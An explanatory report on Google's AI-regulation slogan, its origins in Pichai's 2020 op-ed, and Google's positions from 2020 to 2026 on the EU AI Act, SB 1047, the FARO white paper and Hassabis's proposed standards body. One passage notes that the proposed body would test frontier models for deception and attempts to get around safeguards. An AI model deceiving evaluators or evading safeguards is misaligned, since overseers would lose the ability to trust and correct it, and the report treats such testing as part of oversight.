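# Google's line that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate ..."

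## Where the sentence came from and how it changed

Since 2023, Google has summed up its position on AI law with the line "AI is too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well." Its executives have used it in an op-ed, a podcast, a speech and several blog posts, and it appears in the company's June 2026 white paper on AI governance in the United States. Some people take the line as evidence that one of the largest developers of AI wants governments to regulate the technology, while others take it as a polite way of objecting to whatever rule is being proposed. Most of that disagreement is about what Google has asked for in practice, but some of it comes from confusion about the words. The first half of the line is about three years older than the earliest dated use of the second, yet people often quote the two as though Google's chief executive had written them together.

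That chief executive is Sundar Pichai, who has led Google since 2015. In December 2019 he also took charge of its parent company, Alphabet, when the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up day-to-day work there, as BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported. The first half of the line first appeared in January 2020, in his op-ed for the Financial Times. 9to5Google's *Alphabet and Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation* described the op-ed as his first big public move in the new job.

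### The op-ed of January 2020

The newspaper put the piece online on Sunday 19 January 2020. Pichai (2020) began *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI* with his childhood in India, where getting a telephone spared his family trips to the hospital to collect test results. He then gave three examples of Google's AI work from that month. A model described in *Nature* helped doctors find breast cancer in mammograms. Another produced very local rain forecasts, faster and more accurately than existing methods. Lufthansa was testing whether Google's cloud division could help it reduce flight delays.

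Pichai gave less space to the harms. He observed that cars had brought more accidents and that the internet had made misinformation easier to spread. The two worries he named about AI itself were deepfakes (faked video or audio of real people) and "nefarious uses of facial recognition". He did not mention job losses, weapons or loss of control over AI systems. He did say that companies could not simply build the technology and "let market forces decide how it will be used", a stronger statement than the one people usually quote.

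Pichai then wrote, in the passage usually quoted from 2020, that he had no doubt AI "needs to be regulated. It is too important not to." He added, "The only question is how to approach it." In these lines he supports regulation but doesn't say what form it should take, which is what a legislator would have to decide.

In the next paragraph, Pichai first answered the "how" by pointing to the AI principles that Google had published in 2018. 9to5Google noted that the company drew them up after heavy internal criticism of its military work on drone footage recognition. Google committed to avoid bias, test for safety, protect privacy and stay accountable to people, and it ruled out some uses, including mass surveillance (it revised the principles in 2025). Pichai conceded that principles which "remain on paper are meaningless". He cited fairness tests and independent human-rights assessments as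 proof that Google acted on its principles, and he urged other companies to adopt something similar.

He turned to governments only after that, writing that their regulation "will also play an important role". The order may not mean much, since a chief executive writing about his own company will naturally start with what the company does. Still, anyone who knows only the headline would probably expect regulation to come first.

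Pichai's proposals for the law were fairly general. He said existing rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, could serve as a foundation. Medical-device rules, for instance, were a good starting point for AI-assisted heart monitors, though he thought self-driving cars would need new rules. Good rules would consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability. They would also be proportionate, weighing possible harms, especially in high-risk areas, against the benefits to society. Google offered regulators its "expertise, experience and tools". Pichai closed by suggesting that the biggest risk might be failing to realise AI's benefits, a remark critics have since returned to.

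He did not endorse any bill in the op-ed. The only law he named was the GDPR, which was already in force. He noted that the EU and the United States were starting to develop proposals, but he took no side on them. There was little to take sides on yet, because the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had not published its plans.

### The speech in Brussels

The date matters because the Commission was due, according to an AFP report in the Malay Mail (2020), to present its approach to AI about a month later. On Monday 20 January, the day after the op-ed appeared, Pichai spoke in Brussels at Bruegel, an economic think tank. The programme for Bruegel's *Partnering with Europe on responsible AI* (2020) lists a twenty-minute keynote by him, then a discussion with the think tank's director, Guntram Wolff.

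Parts of that approach had already leaked. Drozdiak (2020), in *‘A.I. needs to be regulated’*, reported that an early draft might place binding requirements on developers in "high-risk sectors" such as health care and transport, and might make companies disclose how they build their systems. Reuters' *Google owner calls for 'proportionate approach' to AI regulation* (2020) cited an 18-page version and described the Commission as taking a tougher line than the United States, whose government had issued guidelines that month meant to limit overreach by the authorities. In Brussels, Pichai was also due to meet Margrethe Vestager, who had fined Google more than 8 billion euros as the EU's competition commissioner. Drozdiak added that she now oversaw the plans for AI legislation as well.

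Pichai was therefore asking for proportionate rules in front of the people writing them, while they could still change the draft. This was lobbying, but the timing does not show that he was insincere, because a company that wanted sensible regulation would have picked the same week.

The speech and the op-ed are separate texts that overlap. *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), an Associated Press report carried by Daily Sabah, quotes the transcript of the speech. In the transcript, the statement that AI needs to be regulated is followed directly by "The question is how best to approach this." The op-ed puts "It is too important not to" between the two. Smolaks (2020) wrote in *Alphabet CEO* that the Financial Times had published the speech afterwards, but the op-ed came first and is a different text. The op-ed contained no specific proposals, and Daily Sabah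 noted that the speech didn't either.

Two days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Pichai compared AI to the climate. BNN Bloomberg quoted him as arguing that no country or group of countries could make AI safe alone, so the world needed a global framework like the Paris climate accord. He called the existing American and European frameworks a "great start".

### From Pichai's opinion to company language

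Google soon adopted the 2020 sentence as its own. Its policy paper *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI*, apparently from 2020, says, "We have argued that AI is too important not to regulate". A second Google paper, the undated *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, credits the idea to Pichai.

Neither paper pairs the sentence with "too important not to regulate well", but both follow it with a qualification. In the second paper it reads, "The challenge is to do so in a way that is proportionately tailored" to reduce risks while still leaving room for innovation. The second half of the line would later express roughly the same thing. The idea that regulation could be done badly, and that Google had views about how, was there from the start, including in the op-ed's call for "sensible" rules.

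Google's early 2023 statement *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)* calls for regulation that encourages innovation and prevents harmful uses, but it contains neither half of the line. Pichai signed it with four senior colleagues, including Demis Hassabis of the AI laboratory DeepMind and James Manyika, who later repeated the first half.

### The second half

The earliest use with a firm date is in an interview with Pichai that the technology podcast Hard Fork released on 31 March 2023. That week Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

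When the hosts asked Pichai about the letter, he replied that "A.I. is too important an area not to regulate" and added, "It's also too important an area not to regulate well" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). In the same answer he brought up the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where biologists worked out voluntary limits on recombinant DNA research, and called such efforts good ways to think about the problem. A voluntary agreement among scientists is an odd example of regulating well, if regulation means law. But he was speaking in conversation, and a little later he insisted that governments had a role. When one host suggested that he could email his engineers and tell them to take a break, Pichai answered that a pause would achieve little if other companies carried on, and that there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments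 involved".

In 2020 Pichai was addressing officials who were deciding whether and how to write rules. In March 2023 he was responding to people who wanted development to stop, and regulation was the milder option. The second half of the line suits that situation, because it lets a speaker accept the general demand for government action without committing to a halt. Nobody is in favour of regulating badly, so that half rules nothing out unless the speaker says what "well" means.

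Pichai may not have been the first to use the pairing. Google's *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress*, a blog post from the same spring, also has both halves, introduced by "As we've said for years". The post mentions the rollout of Bard, Google's chatbot, released in March 2023, and Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, referred to it on 19 May as something he had written "a few weeks ago", so it could have appeared before or after the podcast. The sentence after the line begins "The challenge is to do it in a way that mitigates risks", which is close enough to the older *Recommendations* paper to suggest that someone was working from it. "For years" was accurate about the first half and the general position, but it is doubtful for the exact pairing, which the earlier papers lack.

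Walker used the full line again in that 19 May post, *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023), this time prefacing it with "As we've said before". He was introducing a white paper of recommendations to governments, and argued that calls to halt progress were unlikely to succeed.

Four days later, on 23 May 2023, the Financial Times published a second op-ed by Pichai, *Building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters*, as he returned to Europe. This op-ed is often credited as the source of the line. In it, he recalled saying in 2020 that AI needed regulation that balanced innovation against potential harms, then wrote "I still believe" and gave the full line. The word "still" probably caused much of the later confusion, because readers can take it to mean that he had used the same wording three years before. The 2020 text lacks the second half of the line, though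 it does call for that balance in other words.

Business Insider's *Google's CEO Sundar Pichai says AI is 'too important not to regulate well'* (2023), which covered the second op-ed, has only the second half of the line in its headline. The body of the article omits the word "to", so the quotation ends "too important not regulate well".

### "We've long said"

By the autumn Google was presenting the line as a long-held position. On 28 November 2023 Walker was back in Brussels to address a European business summit, while EU negotiators were settling the last details of the AI Act, the law that had grown out of the plans of 2020. Foo (2023), in *AI legal framework needs to promote innovation, senior Google executive says*, quoted the prepared text, which introduces the full line with "We've long said". The earliest dated use was then eight months old. Walker went on to say he wanted "the best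 AI regulations, not the first AI regulations". The negotiators hoped for a deal within about a week, so this was an argument for not hurrying, and it gave the second half of the line a practical purpose that it had lacked on the podcast.

In the United States, Walker (2024) used the line to introduce seven principles for regulating AI. He put it under the headline of *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, published on 26 June 2024, and also opened the text with it, again prefaced by "We've long said". He then asked what it meant in practice, now that legislators "from Connecticut to California" were proposing their own laws, and offered the principles as an answer.

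Two years later, the full line closes the introduction to Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper proposing an industry-funded, federally supervised regulator for the most advanced models. Walker (2026) announced the paper on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. The lead-in this time is "As we have long said", which was true of both halves of the line after more than three years of steady use.

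In the most recent case, Manyika, now Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society, told Bloomberg that the company thought AI "too important not to regulate". The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal wrote up the interview on 5 October 2026. *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (Kanchwala, 2026) includes only that half of the line, along with Manyika's view that the development of capabilities "should not outrun our ability to manage risks". Because the article is a short write-up of a longer interview, he may have gone on to say "regulate well", so it does not show that Google had gone back to the wording of 2020.

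## What Google means by regulating well

*Recommendations for Regulating AI* is Google's fullest account of good regulation, and Walker gave shorter versions in May 2023 and June 2024. Six ideas recur in these texts. They address different questions, so a law can satisfy one and fail another, although they sound alike and Google tends to list them together.

### Six tests for a rule

To keep regulation proportionate, Google's *Recommendations* asked regulators to decide how strict a rule should be by weighing the severity and likelihood of a harm against what people would lose by going without the AI system. Google suggested rating severity and likelihood on five-level scales. A catastrophic but very unlikely harm can then count as high risk, and so can a minor but very likely one. This approach allows strict rules for dangerous uses, but not the same rules for every use in a sector. For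 example, policing is a sensitive field, but an AI-assisted email system in a police station is not especially risky.

Google also called on regulators to hold an AI system to the same standard as the people or process it would replace, not to expect perfection. It accepted some exceptions: a less accurate system might be tolerable in a medical crisis with too few qualified staff, and a system might have to be much better than people at work that plenty of them are happy to do.

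Building on existing law means first checking whether a new rule is needed. "If something is illegal without AI, then it's illegal with AI," Walker wrote in 2024, adding that legislators should find and fill the gaps in current law. For example, discrimination law covers a loan decision whether a loan officer or an algorithm makes it. Google conceded in the *Recommendations* that some AI systems could have unfair effects that existing law does not anticipate. The test therefore allows new laws, provided that whoever proposes them shows the gap in existing law.

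Sectoral regulation assigns oversight of AI to the agencies that already know each field, rather than to a single regulator for every use of AI. Health agencies would judge AI in medical devices, and energy regulators would judge AI in power grids. This is separate from building on existing law, since Congress could pass an entirely new statute on AI in aircraft and have the aviation regulator enforce it.

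In a sectoral system, a banking or transport agency may know little about machine learning. Google's remedy is a hub-and-spoke model. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* reports that in 2023 the company proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the hub. NIST would give technical guidance to the other agencies, which would remain responsible for oversight. It is part of the Commerce Department and has no regulatory powers, so it could advise but not order a company to do anything.

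Under the principle of "outputs, not inputs", regulators could ban a harmful result but not set rules for how engineers train a model. Walker's reason was that computer science changes too fast for regulators to manage. The principle also suits Google commercially, most clearly in copyright. Google holds that training on public web pages is fair use, and in its 2026 white paper it wanted the legal test to be whether a particular output copies an existing work. This approach offers little to a writer who objects to the training itself, beyond a machine-readable way for website owners to opt out.

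Finally, international alignment is about how many sets of rules a company has to follow. In 2023 Walker called for common approaches that "reflect democratic values and avoid fragmentation", and a year later he complained of more than 600 AI bills in American states alone. Alignment would exclude even a sensible rule if only one place had it, but countries could in principle align on strict rules. The examples Walker praised in 2023 were not strict: Singapore's AI Verify testing framework, Britain's "pro-innovation approach" and NIST's risk management framework. None of them was a binding AI statute. He also suggested that leading companies form a Global Forum on AI.

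Five of the six, all but proportionality, appear among Walker's seven principles of June 2024. His other two were support for responsible innovation, including public spending on research and safeguards, and a "sound copyright balance" along the lines just described.

In the *Recommendations*, Google also took a firm view on who should carry the burden of regulation, which none of these labels covers. It said the organisation deploying an AI system should assess its risks before launch, because only that organisation knows the intended use. Google compared suppliers of general-purpose components to brickmakers, who cannot predict every building their bricks will go into. This argument is reasonable for many ordinary products, but it also relieves component suppliers such as Google of that burden.

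### The bills Google endorsed in 2024

When Walker presented the seven principles, he also endorsed five bills from the AI roadmap that a bipartisan group of four senators had released the month before. PYMNTS's *AI Regulation* named two of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act. Google's separate recommendations, *Unlocking AI’s potential in North America*, called for the CREATE AI Act to pass, so that was very likely a third. The other two are harder to identify because *Senate Artificial Intelligence Working Group Releases Landmark Policy Roadmap*, by Joynes, Anderson and colleagues, counted six bills, while Walker counted five.

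| Bill on the Senate roadmap | What it would do | Google's support |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Formally establish the US AI Safety Institute; fund prize competitions | Named in press coverage |
| AI Grand Challenges Act | Fund prizes for AI research | Named in press coverage |
| CREATE AI Act | Set up a national resource giving researchers computing power and datasets | Google urged its passage elsewhere |
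| Small Business Technological Advancement Act | Let the Small Business Administration lend money for software and cloud services | Probable |
| Workforce DATA Act | Have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure the effect of automation on workers | Probable |
| AI Advancement Act, section 3 | Make financial regulators report on gaps in their knowledge of AI | Possible |

None of the six bills, including whichever one Google passed over, would have prohibited AI developers from doing anything. They would have funded research, lent money or collected information. The nearest thing to oversight is the AI Safety Institute, which SIIA, a software trade association, welcomed as a step towards a framework for safety and security. The small-business bill would have helped firms buy cloud services, which Google sells. The senators chose the list, and Walker wrote that Google also supported legislation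 in other areas. But he had just asked what regulating well means in practice, and the content of these bills does not answer that.

The bills also moved slowly. The Future of AI Innovation Act failed to get into the annual defence bill in 2024, and its sponsors revived it in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Senators brought back the CREATE AI Act that April, as Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) reported. Google endorsed more bipartisan bills in 2026, these on jobs and training.

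### The white paper of June 2026

The white paper contains Google's first detailed plan for an institution to regulate AI developers specifically. Google had taken a step toward this in comments to the US government, apparently from 2025, when it asked for "market-driven and widely adopted technical standards and security protocols for frontier models". By June 2026 it was proposing a body to set those standards and check that companies followed them.

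The plan first divides AI into frontier models and widely deployed AI, such as everyday chatbots. Google would put frontier models, which raise national-security risks, under a new Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO. It sees no need for a new regime for widely deployed AI and would use or amend existing law. Chatbots would still have to remind children that a chatbot is not a person, avoid encouraging emotional dependency and respond to signs of self-harm with crisis resources. AI services that generate media would have to embed a watermark or similar record of origin.

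Google describes the second category as applications that run on less capable models, but a company can run an everyday chatbot on its most capable model. The two regimes therefore make more sense as a division of risks than of products. FARO would deal with the model's ability to help with an attack, and consumer law with how the chatbot treats a fourteen-year-old.

FARO would be a private body with industry funding, so it could pay market salaries and hire people who understand the technology. Some of its staff could hold security clearances. Its board would mix independent directors with industry representatives, though Google did not say which group would have the majority. A federal agency would supervise it and hold an "ultimate veto". Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department for this role.

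A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google proposed an initial threshold, already used in other regulations, of 10^26 floating-point operations (the individual calculations a computer performs in training a model). Google thought this was a poor measure that would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. It wanted NIST or FARO to promptly replace the threshold with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks, or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A month later, in a discussion of the same problem on the AI law podcast *Scaling Laws*, Walker pointed out that smaller models were becoming increasingly capable (Frazier and Walker, 2026).

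Each member would then publish a safety framework and follow it. It would set out levels of risk with a response to each, security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), internal oversight, and a plan for serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the company would attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. It would also give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive security fields.

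Once a year, professional auditors would check whether the company had done what it promised in its framework. They would work from a standard set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before they finalised the report. The report would go to FARO in confidence. Letting a company respond first is common in auditing and may get problems fixed sooner, but because the report would also be confidential, the public might never learn about them.

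Google called these audits "procedural". An auditor would check whether a company had kept its promises, but not whether the promises were good enough or the model was safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Google argued that auditors have nothing else to measure against because nobody has agreed standards for a safe frontier model yet. Once FARO had adopted such standards, the audits could become "substantive" and test the models themselves. Google also hoped that other countries would accept FARO's verification automatically, in which case international alignment would mean alignment with an American body.

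### What would be binding

When Walker announced the paper, he wrote that the new organisation could "verify independent, voluntary audits". In the paper, Google compared FARO to bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members". The two descriptions are consistent only if they apply to different parts of the plan or to different times.

Google's wording suggests that audits would be optional at first and might become mandatory later. Until national benchmarks exist, laboratories "could" hire auditors. Later they "could be required" to submit their models to substantive audits. Google used firmer language for publishing a framework ("should") and for the attestation before release ("would"), but it did not specify a penalty for refusing to do either, or give FARO an express power to stop a release. It wrote that developers of frontier models "would become" members without explaining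 what would make them join. Presumably Congress would have to pass a law, and how binding the requirements were would depend mostly on what that law contained.

Google's comparisons leave unclear whether participation would be compulsory. Its main model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street and licenses its professionals, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explained. FINRA's members pay for it, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, and a brokerage cannot simply opt out. But the list of models also includes the American Medical Association, and doctors can practise without joining that. On the podcast with Frazier and Walker, Walker spoke of "light-touch regulation" and compared the standard to a Good Housekeeping seal of approval,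 which is optional for manufacturers.

In the *Recommendations*, Google saw a "sensible balance" in "requiring" organisations that develop or use AI to have independent auditors periodically examine their governance processes. Google asked for less on audits in its 2026 announcement, even though the models had become far more capable by then.

### Hassabis's version

Three weeks after the white paper, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which was much clearer about what would become compulsory. It proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA and paid for mostly by industry. Laboratories would begin by voluntarily giving the body their models up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis told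 Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted the body set up within months, ideally before the end of the year.

Under the white paper, a company would at first vouch for its own conduct, whereas Hassabis would have outsiders examine the model from the start, though only with the company's consent. He would identify frontier models by benchmarks immediately, without the computing threshold. He would test for dangerous knowledge, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough, a power Google did not propose for FARO.

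Hassabis published the essay under his own name, and it would be a mistake to treat every line as company policy. Walker was still using the phrase "light-touch" two weeks later. Hassabis's plan was also not the toughest the industry proposed. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency able to block a release from the first day, while Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum under American leadership. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, noted that all three wanted independent testing before release. The first stage of FARO, with its attestations and procedural audits, falls short of that.

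### Three cases

An AI-assisted heart monitor is the easiest case, and Google's position on it has hardly changed. In 2020 Pichai thought medical-device rules were a good starting point. Under the *Recommendations*, a health regulator would judge the monitor against existing care, and whoever deployed it, rather than the supplier of a general-purpose component inside it, would assess the risks. Google was wary of requiring a person to approve every output, because delaying an automatic safety response could put someone in danger. The 2024 principles would add technical help from NIST. Under the 2026 plan, the health regulator would still oversee the monitor even if it ran on a frontier model, although the developer of that model would separately answer to FARO.

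Self-driving cars need more new law, as Pichai said in 2020. The *Recommendations* used them as an example of a system that might have to perform significantly better than people, with "far fewer accidents than human drivers". That is a demanding standard for a company whose parent owns Waymo, the robotaxi operator. Under Google's 2024 approach, a transport agency with support from NIST would have filled gaps in the traffic and vehicle laws and judged the cars by their crashes rather than by the design of their software. The 2026 paper has no separate proposal for road safety, but its general approach to widely deployed AI would have the same result. Walker mentioned Waymo on the podcast as a technology that people come to trust by riding in it.

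The answer for the third case, a frontier model able to help with cyberattacks, is different in each period. Under the *Recommendations*, the organisation using the AI would assess the risk, but here the user is the attacker, who will not do so. The brickmaker argument also fails, because the supplier may be the only party able to prevent the harm. Google did allow that a catastrophic but unlikely harm could count as high risk, and it wrote that companies should sometimes hold back a dangerous system until better protections exist, but it left that decision to the companies.

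In 2023 Walker warned that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated, and asked for technical and commercial safeguards and for trade controls on particular kinds of software. The 2024 principles did little to address this risk. Hacking is already illegal, so there was no obvious gap in the law to fill. Walker also wanted intervention "at points of actual harm", which for a cyberattack come after the model's release and probably after the attack. No existing agency was an obvious choice to examine the model beforehand. Under the 2026 plan, the developer would have duties before release because of what the model could do, even if no one had misused it yet.

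Walker argued in 2024 that a general-purpose technology should not have a single regulator, "any more than we have a Department of Engines". Google can fairly say that FARO is consistent with this, because it would cover only a small number of models and a few extreme risks, while hospitals, banks and carmakers would keep their present regulators. Governments similarly certify aircraft engines before they fly without running a department for all engines.

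FARO fits less well with the rest of Google's 2024 position. Under that position, the hub would advise while the agencies regulated particular uses, but FARO would set and enforce standards for a general-purpose model before anyone had chosen a use for it. Google also wanted those standards to cover "building, testing, and deploying" the models. That seems to conflict with its principle of regulating outputs, not inputs, because building a model is an input on any ordinary reading. The 2026 paper avoids the conflict by applying the principle only to widely deployed AI. On the podcast, though, Walker called it a "guiding principle" when Frazier asked whether FARO might discourage new technical approaches. FARO could set a goal, such as resistance to theft of the weights, and let each company choose how to meet it, but it would still be regulating how companies build AI, so on frontier models,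 at least, Google had changed its mind about where regulation should begin.

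## What Google asked for when laws were proposed

Google's general principles are broad enough to fit many positions, so its position is clearer in its responses to draft laws and government consultations. Between 2020 and 2026 the company endorsed some bills by name, opposed at least one, and signed a European code that it had complained about. It wrote in its 2026 white paper that it had supported state safety laws, but did not name them.

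### The EU AI Act

When the European Commission consulted on its first AI plans in 2020, Google used *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper* to applaud the idea of building a European AI "ecosystem". But in another EU filing, *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, it said the existing liability rules were still adequate and that strict liability, meaning responsibility for damage without proof of fault, was unnecessary. Google said it had seen no real-world evidence of a problem. The EU nevertheless extended its strict product-liability rules to software, including AI, in 2024, though the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability the next year.

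The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act put most of its duties on high-risk applications such as hiring software. After ChatGPT came out, legislators also wanted duties on the underlying models, since thousands of applications might depend on one model. By October 2023 they were discussing requirements for all foundation models (large models that other products build on), with additional requirements for "very capable" ones and for general-purpose systems "at scale".

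Google set out its objections that month in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It wanted negotiators to reject the category for systems at scale, and to regulate general-purpose AI only when it was used in a high-risk application. For the most advanced models, it proposed that the Commission write a code of practice with industry and AI experts. If legislators insisted on an extra tier, Google wanted them to assign models to it based on their performance in tests, and to leave the details to voluntary codes.

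In much of the paper, Google argued against using computing power to decide which models to regulate. It imagined two models trained with the same number of operations. One developer checks the data for bias and keeps testing the model for safety, while the other does neither. Both models would fall on the same side of any computing threshold, though one is clearly safer. Google preferred something like "crash tests for cars instead of assessing details of their production".

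This is a good argument against treating computing power as a measure of risk, but a weaker one against using it to decide which companies to examine first. Google admitted that performance tests were still at an early stage and would need constant updating, so a law that applied only once good tests existed might have covered nobody for years. By contrast, a company can estimate how much computing it will use before it trains anything.

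Google also opposed requiring every developer to undergo red-teaming by outsiders, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It cited the lack of settled standards and qualified testers, and the risk that one tester would learn several competitors' secrets. Google proposed that developers disclose their testing methods but not the results. They would assess their own compliance, subject to checks by regulators, because Google saw no "concrete risk" from foundation models of any capability. That claim is hard to reconcile with its statement, a few pages earlier, that very capable models have new capabilities "that could present new risks".

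Like Google, other groups wanted lighter rules. PYMNTS's *Google Exec* reported that 32 European digital associations had backed a French, German and Italian proposal to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency requirements.

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that gave Google part of what it wanted. They created a code of practice and dropped the separate tier for systems at scale. But they also gave developers of general-purpose models duties that apply regardless of how the models are used, including documentation and a copyright policy. They presumed that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations posed "systemic risk". Developers of those models also have to evaluate them, test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents.

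The EU's code of practice for AI models was ready in July 2025. Signing was optional, but a company could use the code to show that it was meeting its mandatory duties under the AI Act. Meta refused to sign. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it would sign and that the final text was better than the first draft, but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets could hold back European AI. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) confirmed on 30 July that Google would not opt out of any part of the code. This is probably the best example of Google accepting more regulation than it had asked for, although it would have faced most of the same duties without signing.

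Google later accepted some of what it had resisted in Brussels. In 2023 it wanted rules on watermarks to stay voluntary, but in 2026 it asked Congress to make them compulsory. It also accepted a computing threshold as a temporary measure. Its support for outside audits is less of a reversal, because those audits would at first be procedural.

### A regulator for AI in Washington

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on how to hold AI systems accountable. The request was not about a bill, but there was already a dispute over which institutions should oversee AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate in May that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Microsoft also favoured a new agency.

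In its June filing, Google opposed a "Department of AI" and recommended the hub-and-spoke model instead. Walker made the same case in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, where he compared AI to electricity, which no single body governs. The Commerce Department agency published its conclusions in March 2024. It went further than voluntary standards, wanting the government to require independent evaluations of high-risk AI, but it had no power to set up a new regulator.

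### California's SB 1047

The bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 was a more demanding test, because it would have imposed enforceable duties on Google in its home state for its most advanced models. According to a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the bill then covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down.

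Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, such as $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. It would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor. The state attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The committee did not think this was too burdensome, because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

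Google opposed the bill. It warned lawmakers in a letter that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment" (quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). The Markup noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft had written long letters but said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, and Google declined to comment on them. Google was not on the committee's list of registered opponents in June, so it may have sent its letter later.

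Wiener softened the bill in August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), he removed a perjury penalty, changed the legal standard for developers and dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state body that would have received the safety protocols. Anthropic had asked for changes and then cautiously supported the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google still opposed it.

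Trade associations used stronger language. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its co-signatories asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, complaining of "unrealistic guarantees" and "industry-killing" requirements. Even the June version of the bill specified that "reasonable assurance" of safety did not mean full certainty. Google belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which also opposed the bill, but such associations represent many companies, so their letters are poor evidence of what any one member would have accepted.

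Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. Google had made a similar argument in Brussels. It thanked him and said it looked forward to working with the state and federal governments on "appropriate safeguards".

Much of SB 1047 resembles the national plan Google proposed in 2026. Both set a threshold of 10^26 operations and call for a written safety framework, security for the model's weights and outside audits. In the June version of the bill, developers' fees would have funded the Frontier Model Division, much as industry would fund FARO. But the division would have answered to a five-member public board with one seat for the AI industry, and the bill included penalties and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, both of which Google's plan lacks. Unless Google has since changed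 its mind about safety frameworks and audits, its objection in 2024 was probably to the liability, to a state being in charge, or to both.

### The principles without their list

In February 2025 Google revised the AI principles that Pichai had cited in 2020 as an example of how to approach regulation. It deleted the section listing applications it would not pursue, which included weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google now promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but the principles no longer exclude any category of use.

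Hassabis and Manyika explained the change in a company blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018 and that countries were competing to lead in it. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. On this reasoning, refusing all work on weapons could leave democratic governments worse off.

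Even if one accepts that reasoning, the change arguably damaged Pichai's earlier argument. He had cited the list to show that Google could restrain itself, but Google could also delete it without asking anyone. Wiener had defended binding rules by arguing that nobody knows "who will run these companies in a year or five years", and Google made this change even without a new chief executive.

### The AI Action Plan and preemption

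A month later, Google answered the Trump administration's request for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. It asked the federal government to preempt state laws affecting frontier models, so that developers would face one national framework.

Google wanted liability to fall on whoever had the most control over a given step. As in the *Recommendations*, that would usually be the customer using a model, not its original developer. Google also defended fair use, as it would again in 2026, and copyright exceptions for text and data mining.

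Preemption need not mean less regulation, because Congress could replace the state laws with a strict federal one. But in March 2025 there was no federal law on frontier models, and preempting the state laws before passing one would have removed the only binding rules on offer in the United States.

The administration did part of what Google had asked. In its July 2025 plan, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, but it did not settle the copyright question. Congress came closer to blocking state laws. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Google's submission came before the moratorium and asked for a national framework, so it should not be read as endorsing the moratorium. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge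 state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself override a state law, and New York enacted its own law on frontier AI the same month.

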